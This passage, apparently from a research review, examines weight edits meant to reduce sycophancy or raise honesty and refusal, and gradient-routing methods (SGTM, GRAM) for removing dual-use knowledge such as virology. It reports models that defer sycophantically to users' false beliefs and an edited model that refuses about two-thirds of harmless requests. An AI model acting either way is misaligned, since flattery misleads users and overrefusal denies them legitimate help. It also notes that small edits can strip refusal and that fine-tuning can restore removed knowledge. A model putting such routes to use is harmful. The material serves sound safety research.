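Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran that test on another edit. They estimated how much each weight w contributes to sycophantic answers as −w(∂ℓ/∂w), where ℓ is the loss on those answers. A high value means that setting the weight to zero should make the answers less probable. After excluding weights that mattered for ordinary questions, they zeroed the top 1,000 in Llama-3.1-8B and in Qwen2.5-7B, or about one in ten million of the weights they could have chosen.

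The edit reduced sycophancy on new questions, on a held-out dataset, and under kinds of pressure absent from the examples used to pick the weights. Scores on reading, factual knowledge and coding changed little. But the models became less responsive to experts, reference works and tool results, even when the source was right and the model was wrong.

Shapira and colleagues took more care than most to rule out damage to the model. Zeroing random weights of similar size left general performance largely unchanged. The edited models could also still learn the meaning of made-up labels from a few examples in the prompt, so they had kept their general ability to use context. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with fresh examples.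 The two behaviors therefore depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

These results make sycophancy look more like a habit than a value. Shapira and colleagues told four commercial models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private fact-checker would. The user's false belief swayed the models about equally in both cases, but if sycophancy came from a wish for approval, it should have weakened when the user couldn't see the answer. The models seem to treat any claim in the prompt as evidence and to give unsupported claims too much weight. The edit weakened that tendency for both good and bad claims.

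Differences between unedited models follow the same pattern. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much better if judged only on sycophancy, but it also ignored most of the suggestions that deserved attention.

The edit also did not consistently reduce other behavior that people call sycophantic, such as overpraising a user's work. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) likewise separated sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise inside models. A model that had come to value candor over approval should have shown less of both.

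Restricting training to a few neurons does not solve the measurement problem. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 3% of the MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B on non-sycophantic answers. The model's preference for the sycophantic option fell from 91% to 50% on questions about language research and from 90% to 50% on philosophy, but rose from 50% to 80% on politics. A model would score 50% if it ignored the user's opinion, which is the aim, but also if it guessed. The rise on politics suggests that the training did not make the model generally indifferent to what users want to hear.

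### From a steering direction to an edit

Sun and colleagues started from a steering vector, a direction in a model's activations associated with a trait. They collected responses with and without the trait, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. For refusal, they compared refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to harmless ones. For truthfulness, they used a second model to classify answers as truthful or not.

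Researchers usually add such a vector to the activations every time the model runs. Steer2Edit builds it into the weights instead, with a separate rank-one edit for each attention head and MLP neuron:

ΔW = λv̂k̂ᵀ, where k̂ = Wᵀv / ‖Wᵀv‖

Here v is the steering vector and v̂ is the same vector scaled to length one. Since k̂ comes from the component's own weights, the edit strengthens or weakens whatever the component already contributes along v. It leaves the rest of the component's output alone. The strength λ depends on g, the cosine of the angle between v and the component's average output:

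λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

The settings ρ and α control the size of the edits and how many components receive one. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.6, a component with g = 0.5 gets a λ of 1, and one with g = −0.4 gets −0.5. Any component with g between −0.3 and 0.3 does not change.

The table gives the results for two traits. The safety score is the share of jailbreak prompts (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards) that the model refused. The truthfulness score is how often the model gave a true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one. The ability score is average accuracy on math, coding and commonsense questions.

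| Model | Trait | Trait score before and after | Ability before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Safety | 49.9% → 88.2% | 35.5% → 28.0% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | Safety | 66.6% → 97.0% | 51.8% → 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Safety | 73.9% → 98.2% | 76.6% → 76.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Truthfulness | 40.3% → 53.1% | 65.8% → 62.7% |

The damage to other abilities varies a great deal between models. The Qwen model lost almost nothing. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the edit made the intended change but also lowered accuracy on school math from 48.3% to 26.9%.

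A model can also resist jailbreaks by refusing everything, so Sun and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless requests that sound risky. The edit raised its refusal rate on these from 60.1% to 66.4%. Ordinary steering, set to a strength that caused about as many false refusals, stopped only 60.5% of jailbreaks. The edit therefore did more than make the model refuse more often across the board, but the edited model still showed poor judgment, refusing about two-thirds of these harmless requests.

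One of the paper's comparison edits shows that a trait score can be misleading. It changed all the components instead of a selected few, and afterward Llama-3-8B answered no math, coding or commonsense questions correctly. The broken model still scored 58.0% on truthfulness, above the 53.1% of the working edit. The truthfulness test only compares the probabilities of two ready-made answers, so a model can score well without being able to produce a true answer itself.

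Sun and colleagues also adapted AlphaEdit, the fact-editing method, to refusal, but the safety score rose only from 49.9% to 50.3%. They attribute this to AlphaEdit editing only one MLP layer and protecting the model's responses to ordinary prompts, a constraint they consider too restrictive for changing behavior. Other researchers have shown that a small edit can remove refusal as well as strengthen it.

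### Honesty from two words

Most of these methods need someone, or some model, to sort answers into good and bad. Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, tried to avoid this by supplying only the words "honest" and "dishonest". Clark put them into 800 pairs of otherwise identical prompts and recorded the difference in the model's activations, d, before it wrote any answer. Training then fits an adapter that rotates and rescales the main singular directions of selected weight matrices. The adapter has two settings, +1 and −1, which change d by δ₊ and δ₋. The core of the loss is

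cos(δ₊, d) × cos(δ₋, d)

This product is negative when the two settings push in opposite directions along d, so lowering it gives the adapter a reversible effect. Other penalties keep the text fluent and the effects in order. Training does not determine which setting is honest, so Clark has to check some outputs to find out.

On 1,360 everyday dilemmas, the adapter changed 29.9% of Gemma-3-1B's answers to questions involving honesty, and only 1.9% changed in the wrong direction. Prompting the model to be honest or dishonest changed 10.0% of the answers. The transfer from simple sentences to dilemmas about work and family is the study's best evidence that the adapter learned something broader than a memorized phrase.

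The control questions weaken that evidence. Clark added 40 items that honesty should not affect, such as arithmetic and favorite colors, and the adapter changed 47.0% of those answers. Clark has elsewhere put this figure at 2.1%, so the extent of the side effects is uncertain. Results from a second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, also suggest a broad effect. Moving from the dishonest to the honest setting shifted its log-odds by 0.8 on honesty questions, 1.0 on math and 1.6 on arbitrary preferences. The math shift might reflect a real change in honesty, since a dishonest model could give wrong sums on purpose. But honesty gives a model no reason to change its favorite color, so at least part of the effect looks like an unintended side effect or a general push toward certain answers.

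The results also varied with the random starting point of training. For courage, one of six values Clark tried, a carefully written prompt worked better than the adapter.

### Long tasks and later training

Most of these tests consist of short questions, many of them multiple choice. An edited model may say it would share credit for a group project, but that answer doesn't show that it would do so when working on one. A stricter test would give the model the project itself, with several days of messages and drafts, and then ask it to write a summary for the teacher. The task would not mention fairness. If the edit had changed a value, the summary should change too, even when an honest account would make the model's own contribution look small. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only text scenarios, and Sun and colleagues, Clark, and Shapira and colleagues report no results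 on long tasks of this kind.

They also do not report what happens when a developer trains the edited model further. That training can change the same weights again and may reward the behavior that the edit removed. If a few thousand examples of polite customer service undid a sycophancy edit, the developer would have to repeat the edit after every update and check each time what else it had changed.

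## How does gradient routing decide where a network learns?

Weight editing requires a researcher to find the right place in a trained network. With gradient routing, the developer first chooses a part of the network, then trains the network so that the unwanted material collects in that part. The weights there are called the forget parameters, which the developer plans to delete, and the rest are the retain parameters.

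### Masking the backward pass

Gradient routing multiplies each example's gradient by a mask before the update:

θ ← θ − η mᵢ ⊙ ∇Lᵢ(θ)

This is the ordinary training step with a mask added. Lᵢ is the loss on example i, and the mask mᵢ holds one number for each weight. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each of these numbers by the matching entry of the gradient. A weight with a 1 updates normally, and a weight with a 0 stays fixed for that example. If an example is labeled as unwanted, the mask has 1s for the forget parameters and 0s for the retain parameters.

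The forward pass and the loss stay the same, so the label affects only where the update goes.

Cloud and colleagues define the method more generally, with masks on the connections inside a network. Let v be any number that the network computes on the way to its output, and let u range over the numbers it computes directly from v. The masked derivative is

∂̃L/∂̃v = Σᵤ αᵢ(v,u) × ∂̃L/∂̃u × ∂u/∂v

Without α, this is the chain rule that ordinary backpropagation uses. The tilde marks a derivative after masking, and αᵢ(v,u) is the weight the developer gives the connection from v to u on training example i. In code, the method takes about one line per layer, which replaces the layer's output a with m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a), where "stop" returns the same value but passes no gradient back. This expression equals a for any m, so it leaves the prediction unchanged but multiplies the gradient by m.

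Masking a neuron's output in this way also changes how earlier layers learn, because their gradients pass through that neuron. It doesn't protect the second matrix of an MLP block, which comes after the neurons, so its gradient never passes through the mask. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compared this method with their own, SGTM, which masks the gradients of the weights themselves, as in the first formula. They trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia and tried to remove knowledge of biology. With the older masks, the fully trained model performed only about as well as a model trained on filtered data did 20% of the way through training.

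### The first demonstrations

Cloud and colleagues began in 2024 with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It compressed each image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to 32 numbers. They let gradients from digits 0 to 4 pass only through the first 16 numbers, and gradients from digits 5 to 9 only through the last 16. To check the split, they trained a separate decoder to rebuild all the digits from the last 16 numbers alone. Its average error per pixel was 0.08 on digits 5 to 9 and 0.32 on digits 0 to 4, and it drew almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

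Routing alone did not produce this split. An autoencoder trained only on the digits 5 to 9 still produces codes from which a decoder can rebuild 0 to 4, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. Cloud and colleagues therefore added a penalty on large values in the code to discourage the network from storing more than it needs. Without the penalty, the test decoder either rebuilt both sets of digits or failed on both, depending on the setup. With the penalty but no routing, its error was 0.13 on each set. A similar experiment on photographs, using a larger network with the penalty, also separated the classes but noticeably lowered accuracy.

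The second demonstration used a language model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next token was "California", the masks blocked gradients in layers 6 to 18 everywhere except in one dimension of the residual stream. After training, "California" was the token most closely aligned with that dimension. "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also near the top of the list, although the researchers had not routed them. Adding a single number to that dimension made the model write about California. The list also includes "Japan" and "London" further down, so the dimension seems to represent places in general, a breadth that the researchers did not control when they chose where the concept would go.

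### Expand, route, ablate

Cloud and colleagues used a three-step procedure to remove a topic. They tested it most thoroughly on a 28-million-parameter model trained on 400,000 simple children's stories. The stories to be forgotten were those that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, about a fifth of the total.

1. *Expand.* They added 64 neurons to the MLP block in each of the first five layers.
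2. *Route.* They trained the whole model from scratch and masked the original neurons in those layers on tokens typical of tree stories. The more a token belonged to tree stories, the stronger the mask.
3. *Ablate.* They deleted the added neurons, then fine-tuned the model very briefly on 64 ordinary stories to repair the damage.

The researchers wanted a model that was bad at predicting stories about trees. They compared the routed model with one made by data filtering, which removes the labeled stories and trains a new model on the rest. When some tree stories had no label, the routed model was worse at predicting tree stories than the filtered one, even after the researchers retrained both on 64 tree stories. With complete labels, the filtered model resisted retraining best. A control model with the same added neurons but no routing performed almost as well after the researchers deleted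 those neurons as before, so the routing caused the effect.

Performance on ordinary stories fell, and it fell further when more data was routed. One sample from the ablated model reads, "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy", with a noun missing, probably "tree". A model trained only on stories without trees writes fluently about something else when given a prompt about an oak.

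The gap may come from a detail of the masks. For a word like "tree", the mask on the original neurons was −0.75 rather than 0. A negative mask reverses the update, so those neurons learned to make "tree" less probable while the added neurons learned to make it more probable. Cloud and colleagues call this an "internal tug of war" and checked whether it explained the whole result. It apparently did not, because the routed models also did worse than a filtered model on the unrouted tokens in tree stories. Some of that difference could still come from general damage, since the routed models were worse on ordinary stories too.

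A larger test used a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss more on ordinary web text (1.94) than on virology text (1.69). The researchers then fine-tuned the model on web text for 32 steps and retrained it on two virology documents. The remaining increase in loss was 0.03 on web text and 0.18 on virology text. Leaving the routed tokens out of the virology score barely changed it, so the effect extended beyond those 20 tokens. But the comparison favors the method, because two documents give a model much less to relearn from than 32 steps of varied text.

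### Why unlabeled examples might follow the labeled ones

If every unwanted example had a label, filtering would be simpler than routing. Routing is attractive mainly because labels are usually incomplete, and Cloud and colleagues proposed absorption to explain why it still works then. In the case of the tree stories, it would happen in three steps:

1. Labeled stories build features in the forget parameters that are useful for tree stories in general.
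2. Those features are also active on unlabeled tree stories, where they improve the predictions and reduce the error.
3. Because less error remains, the retain parameters learn less about trees from those stories.

A model with two numbers shows how this could work. Let r be the amount of a trait in the retain parameters and f the amount in the forget parameters. Both start at zero. The prediction is r + f, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − r − f)². Let e be the remaining error, 1 − r − f. Each training step adds ηe, where η is the learning rate, to each number that the example may update.

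A labeled example updates only f, and an unlabeled one updates both equally. If a fraction p of the examples have labels, then f grows on every example and r on only a fraction 1 − p of them. With small steps and well-mixed examples, r is therefore always 1 − p times as large as f. Training stops when r + f = 1, which gives

r = (1 − p)/(2 − p)

The table compares this with filtering, where the developer removes the labeled examples and trains an ordinary network on the rest. If the rest includes unlabeled examples of the trait, the network will eventually learn the whole trait from them.

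| Fraction of examples with labels | Trait left after routing and ablation | Trait left after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

When half of the examples are labeled, routing leaves a third of the trait in the kept part of the network, while filtering leaves all of it. Much of that advantage does not depend on the labels. Even with no labels, half of the trait ends up in f because f shares the learning. Labeling half of the examples only reduces the amount left in the kept part from 50% to 33%.

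The order of the examples matters too. If all the labeled examples come first, f reaches 1 and leaves no error for r to learn from. If the labeled examples come last, r and f have already settled at one half each, so the labels change nothing.

### Training the parts together and apart

The calculation works only if f contributes to the prediction on unlabeled examples. Suppose the network instead switches f off on those examples. The error on an unlabeled example is then 1 − r, however much f has learned, so r keeps growing until it reaches 1. Deleting f would then not remove the ability to make the prediction, because r could make it alone.

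DEMix, designed by Gururangan and others, gives each domain its own expert. Cloud and colleagues used it to train one expert on labeled tree stories and another on everything else, including the unlabeled tree stories. Only one expert in each layer was active at a time. Unless every tree story had a label, removing the tree expert made the model better at predicting tree stories, because the other expert had trained on far more data. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a modular method that avoids this problem by keeping every module active on unlabeled data.

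Keeping both parts switched on throughout training causes a different problem. Suppose r and f are now the two parts' contributions to a useful skill, such as grammar, that appears in unlabeled examples. Each part learns half of the skill, so deleting f leaves a prediction of only one half. Switching f off for some training examples fixes this. The error on those examples is 1 − r, while the error on the rest is still 1 − r − f. Both errors can reach zero only if r = 1 and f = 0, so training moves the skill into the part the developer will keep.

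The 2024 procedure had no such step, which may be one reason it needed repairs after ablation. SGTM switches the forget parameters off for examples that a classifier confidently marks as harmless, and GRAM trains the core network alone on most batches of general text. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does the same in a separate set of tasks. Without this step, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two of six small test environments and below that of the untrained model in a third. In a larger test, leaving the step out made no significant difference.

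Training the kept part alone requires clean data. If examples of the unwanted trait get in, r can learn the trait from them without f. In the two-number model, even a small share of such examples would eventually bring r to 1. Real training stops long before that point, so a few such examples may do little harm. The danger is greater in reinforcement learning, where a model that learns the trait will produce more examples of it.

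### What the two-number model leaves out

The model gives r and f equal room to learn, but forget regions are usually small. In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues set aside 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer as forget neurons, so the retain neurons outnumbered them 31 to 1. If every neuron learned equally fast from unlabeled examples, labeling half the examples would leave 94% of the trait in the kept part. The method does much better in practice, so absorption in a real network must depend on more than neurons sharing the learning equally.

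Depth is one possible reason. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks in which parallel chains of layers add up to one output. Suppose that each chain has L layers, all with weight w_f in the first chain and w_r in the second. A small training step then changes the two weights in the ratio

(w_f/w_r)^(L−1)

With one layer, the size of a chain's weights doesn't affect how fast it grows, as in the two-number model. With four layers, a chain whose weights are twice as large grows eight times as fast. Labeled examples could first make the forget parameters larger than the others, and unlabeled examples would then widen the gap.

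Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, trained a network with two four-layer chains. When they blocked updates to one chain for the first 150 passes through the data, the other chain learned every feature. Blocking updates late in training had almost no effect. They blocked the chain on all examples rather than only on labeled ones, so the experiment only partly resembles gradient routing. The result still suggests that a developer with few labels should use them early in training.

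Forgetting may also help. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a related method that gives repeated passages their own neurons, which are active less often than the shared ones. It reports that memorized text builds up quickly in those neurons and that other training does not erase it, while a standard network repeatedly learns and forgets the same passage. The two-number model gives a different result if unrelated training slowly erodes r but leaves f alone. Each time r drops, f grows to make up part of the difference, and given enough time the whole trait moves into f.

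The two-number model is also too optimistic because it omits step size and the choice of optimizer. Kim and Lee show that large training steps can undo the effect of a head start. A solution that relies on one chain is unstable at large step sizes, so training spreads the feature across the chains again. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each weight's update by a running average of its recent gradient size. The masks give the retain parameters smaller gradients on average, and Adam partly cancels that difference. With half the labels, this would raise r's final share from 33% to about 41%. Ward and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the running average from the gradients before masking.

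For dispositions, the most serious omission is any difference between examples of the trait, since a single number f covers them all. Absorption requires the features learned from labeled examples to be active on unlabeled ones too. Two stories about trees will probably activate many of the same features. It is less clear that open flattery and failing to mention a flaw in the user's plan would, although people call both sycophancy. If a detector labels only the flattery, the forget parameters may never learn anything that helps predict the failure to mention flaws, and the retain parameters would then learn it as usual.

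### Do the gradients separate?

Most of the evidence for absorption is indirect, because it comes from how well a model performs after ablation. Roland and colleagues found that GRAM removed far more of the targeted knowledge than filtering did when half of the training data had no labels. On the targeted topics, the ablated GRAM model did as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through. The researchers attribute the difference to absorption but say they have not investigated this explanation directly.

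Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to forget. They then gave it new stories with no masks and measured the size of the gradient in each part of the network relative to the size of the weights there. Spanish stories produced much larger relative gradients in the forget parameters than in the retain parameters, and English stories did the opposite. Relative gradients in the forget parameters were also far larger for Spanish than for English.

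The retain parameters showed much less separation, with gradients only slightly larger for English than for Spanish. This seems to conflict with how little Spanish the model retained after ablation, but Shilov and colleagues suggest that a gradient's direction may matter as well as its size. The model in this test had trained with perfect labels, so the measurement shows where the model would learn from new examples once the languages are separated. It does not show that incomplete labels are enough to separate them.

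Ward and colleagues did not find the same pattern in exploratory runs on small reinforcement learning tasks, where gradient sizes did not differ strongly between the forget and retain parameters. They give no figures for these runs, and they call their evidence for absorption weak. Differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Shilov and colleagues trained a whole network from scratch on two languages with largely different vocabularies. Ward and colleagues added two adapters of equal size to a finished model, and the honest and dishonest answers in their tasks often differed by only a few words.

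The two findings may also concern different effects. Ward and colleagues distinguish between a smaller update, which happens when the forget parameters already predict the example well, and a smaller share of the update going to the retain parameters. They call only the second effect "absorption", but the three steps that Cloud and colleagues describe rely mainly on the first. In the two-number model, an unlabeled example always produces equal gradients for r and f, yet f still reduces what r learns by shrinking the error. Similar gradient sizes in the two parts therefore don't rule out absorption in Cloud and colleagues' sense. A more direct test would measure how far an unlabeled example moves the retain parameters with the forget parameters on and then off, at several points during training with incomplete labels.

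## How well do routing and modular training confine knowledge and capabilities?

Most of the larger tests of these methods concern dangerous knowledge, such as advanced virology, which a developer may want to keep out of most deployments but still offer to a vetted vaccine laboratory. Researchers usually compare these methods with data filtering. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to find harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch without it. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, while the models kept their beneficial capabilities.

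Filtering depends on complete labels and produces only one model with a fixed set of capabilities. Routing could help with both problems if deleting the forget parameters leaves a model that has about as little of the targeted knowledge as a filtered one and is no worse at anything else.

### Reading a compute ratio

A raw loss is hard to interpret, because the same drop in loss takes far more training late in a run than early on. Roland and colleagues therefore use a compute ratio. They record how an ordinary baseline model's loss falls during training, then look up how long the baseline took to reach the loss of the model they are testing:

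compute ratio = (baseline steps needed to reach the tested model's loss) / (steps in the baseline's full run)

Suppose the baseline's loss on virology text is 3.15 after 1,000 steps, 2.68 after 5,000 and 2.50 when the run ends at 10,000. A model with a loss of 2.68 then has a compute ratio of 0.5, and one with a loss of 3.15 has a ratio of 0.1. A model that beats the baseline has a ratio above 1. Even successful removal seldom brings the ratio near zero, because knowing general English helps a model predict text on any topic, so the fair comparison is with a filtered model's ratio.

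Shilov and colleagues report a similar measure as a percentage of compute lost, so a 5% penalty corresponds to a ratio of 0.95. Their ratios are only roughly comparable with those of Roland and colleagues because they derive them from the final losses of four baselines of different sizes.

### SGTM and the missing Spanish labels

SGTM (selective gradient masking) reserves 64 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in each layer as forget parameters. It treats each training example according to a classifier's confidence about that example.

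| Example | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the unwanted topic | Normal | Set retain gradients to zero | Forget only |
| Confidently labeled as something else | Switch forget parameters off | Normal | Retain only |
| Unlabeled | Normal | Normal | Both |

To test the effect of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues also trained 64-million-parameter models on the bilingual children's stories with some of the Spanish ones unlabeled. With 1% of the Spanish stories unlabeled, the ablated SGTM model predicted Spanish almost as badly as a model that had never trained on it. A model trained on filtered data that still contained the same 1% predicted Spanish clearly better. SGTM did worse than filtering on English, ending with the loss that the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training.

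The researchers measure leakage as the amount of Spanish text an ordinary model would need to train on to match the ablated model's Spanish ability, as a share of the unlabeled Spanish text. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabeled. The ablated model matched an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.7%. For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition. Leakage in the ablated 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.5% and 2% until more than 40% of the Spanish text was unlabeled.

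Leakage also fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that SGTM will work better at larger scale, but the trend is weaker evidence than it looks because the largest model trained on about eight times as much text as the smallest. The leaked fraction could therefore shrink even if the amount of Spanish that leaked stayed the same. The leakage figures also omit the adjustment to token probabilities that the researchers usually make after deleting weights. Deleting weights can make some tokens extremely improbable, which inflates the loss without removing much knowledge. Without the adjustment, the figures may understate leakage.

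A classifier can also mark harmless text as unwanted. Shilov and colleagues varied the rate of this error and the rate at which the classifier missed unwanted text. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering unless the classifier caught every Spanish story, and its advantage was greatest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of them. Filtering preserved English better at most settings.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

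The more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. An existing topic classifier assigned each article one category, and biology accounted for 3.7% of the tokens. These labels miss a lot of biology, since an article on a disease may contain plenty of it but be labeled "medicine". Shilov and colleagues therefore compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

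The table converts their results to compute ratios.

| Test articles | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Culture, geography, history | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.15 |

SGTM removed the most biology, though by a small margin. Its loss of general knowledge was equivalent to losing about 5% or 6% of the training compute (Shilov and colleagues give both figures). The filtered models score above 1 on general knowledge because they used the same compute on fewer topics. SGTM kept much more knowledge of the neighboring sciences than the strict filter but far less than the weak one. A developer who cares about medicine might reasonably prefer the weak filter, whose biology score was already very low.

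The ablated model's extra loss was spread over many biology tokens rather than a few extreme ones, so it had lost more than a handful of technical words. The pattern was similar when the topic removed was military history and warfare.

In an appendix test, the SGTM model scored only 0.15 on biology before ablation, with the forget parameters still in place. The masks had therefore mostly kept the model from learning biology well, instead of confining that knowledge to the forget parameters. This is fine for a developer who only wants the knowledge gone, but it doesn't help one who also wants to serve the vaccine laboratory. Shilov and colleagues came closer to confining the knowledge by enlarging the forget region to 256 neurons per layer and letting the embeddings and the MLP output matrices learn from all the data. That version scored 0.70 on biology before ablation and 0.12 afterward.

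### How much text it takes to relearn

Removing a capability is a weak safeguard if brief fine-tuning restores it. This tends to happen with post-hoc unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. The best-known method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that its activations on unwanted text move toward random directions while its activations on other text stay the same.

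Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all of each model's weights on an equal mix of biology and other articles until the model's biology loss matched the baseline's.

| Model | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

For SGTM, that is about two-thirds as many tokens as there were in all the biology articles in the original training data. SGTM's slightly worse general ability might explain part of this resistance, so the researchers repeated the test against filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general loss matched SGTM's. SGTM then took about as long to relearn biology as the weak filter. Its loss also fell faster at first, which suggests that ablation had removed some of the biology only superficially.

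### GRAM: a core with switchable modules

SGTM produces two versions of a model, with and without one topic. Roland and colleagues designed GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, to handle several topics in the same training run. Every MLP block has a large core, which is always on, and one small module for each restricted domain. The block adds up the outputs of whichever parts are on:

output = core(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + …

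Here h is the block's input, Eᵢ is the module for domain i, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. The modules are set according to the labels during training and by the developer afterward, so there is no learned router.

Two probabilities control how often the core and the modules learn from the same text. On a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the batch, and the core learns from it with probability p_as. On a batch of general text, the core always learns, and with probability p_cr a randomly chosen module also contributes to the prediction and learns from the batch.

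Both settings involve a trade-off. In a small test, raising p_as from 0 to 1 improved the score on topics whose module was on from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also raised the score on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89, because more of their content had reached the core. With p_cr at 0, the core scored 0.98 on general text by itself and 0.87 with a module on, because the modules had never trained on general text. With p_cr at 1, the core always trained alongside a module, and its score without one dropped to 0.79. Intermediate values of p_cr gave scores of about 0.93 with or without a module.

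Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains GRAM through its simplest case, in which only the virology module learns from virology text. In the realistic tests, Roland and colleagues set p_as to 0.5, so by design the core also learned from about half of the virology batches.

### Five methods on children's stories

Roland and colleagues first compared methods on two million synthetic children's stories covering 48 labeled topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, each got a module in a 26-million-parameter model. Stories on the other 44 topics formed the general data.

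LoRA branching starts with a model trained only on the general data, freezes it, and trains a separate adapter for each topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that pushes a finished model toward random guessing on unwanted text. DEMix's experts are all the same size and have no shared core. The last column gives the score on removed topics after brief fine-tuning on 128 passages from each topic.

| Method | General topics | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
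|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA branching | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM's results are very close to those of filtering in every column. Its 0.77 on removed topics looks high only because all the stories share the same simple English. In one prompt, a boy wakes to a strange whirring sound. The GRAM model continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard when its alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off. The filtered model also produced a robot.

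LoRA branching removed more than GRAM but was worse on general topics, partly because it used some of its compute on the adapters. Fine-tuning almost completely reversed MaxEnt's removal. DEMix forgot the most only because it had learned so little. Roland and colleagues attribute this to the missing core, since each expert had to learn basic English from its own share of the data. That explains the results on the four small topics better than the score of 0.25 on general topics, where the expert had 44 topics to learn from. The result may therefore partly reflect this particular implementation.

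GRAM also worked with more modules. With 20 restricted topics instead of four, scores on general and kept topics stayed near 0.9, while those on removed topics stayed clearly lower.

### Four dual-use domains

The main test used models with 800 million parameters. The general data consisted of 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The four restricted domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, a less common programming language that stood in for a company's private codebase. Each domain added only about 40 million tokens. The general data included papers in the same format as the restricted ones, so that a difference in scores would reflect the subject rather than the format.

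Deleting GRAM's modules removed knowledge of the four domains about as thoroughly as filtering did, and performance on general text stayed close to the baseline's. With the virology module on, the model scored about 0.98 on virology. Turning a module up gradually from 0 to 1 smoothly improved performance in its domain, while general performance stayed flat. Filtering needed a separate training run for each of five versions of the model (one with general knowledge only and four with a single domain added), whereas GRAM produced all five from one run.

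For the relearning test, Roland and colleagues simulated an attacker who had 512 passages from each removed domain, about 1.3% of the baseline's training text on it, and could train on them for up to 200 passes. Filtering and GRAM held up about equally well. MaxEnt again lost most of its effect, even though the researchers had tuned it separately for each version of the model. Since RMU's effect also faded quickly, a single badly tuned baseline is unlikely to explain the weakness of post-hoc unlearning. The attack was modest, though, and the researchers expect that an attacker with much more text could partly restore even a filtered model.

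### Where LoRA keeps up and where it doesn't

LoRA branching did as well as GRAM in the 800-million-parameter test. It matched filtering on general text, on the kept domains and on the removed domains, resisted relearning, and used no more compute than GRAM. A developer who has reliable labels and only needs one restricted domain at a time has little reason to choose GRAM over it. Roland and colleagues caution that low-rank adapters are suited to small domains and a single pass through the data, and might struggle with more to learn.

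The important difference between GRAM and branching is whether the modules train together with the core from the start or on top of a frozen core. In an experiment with a 100-million-parameter model, the researchers built GRAM's modules out of LoRA adapters and used small MLP modules for branching. This swap made little difference to either method.

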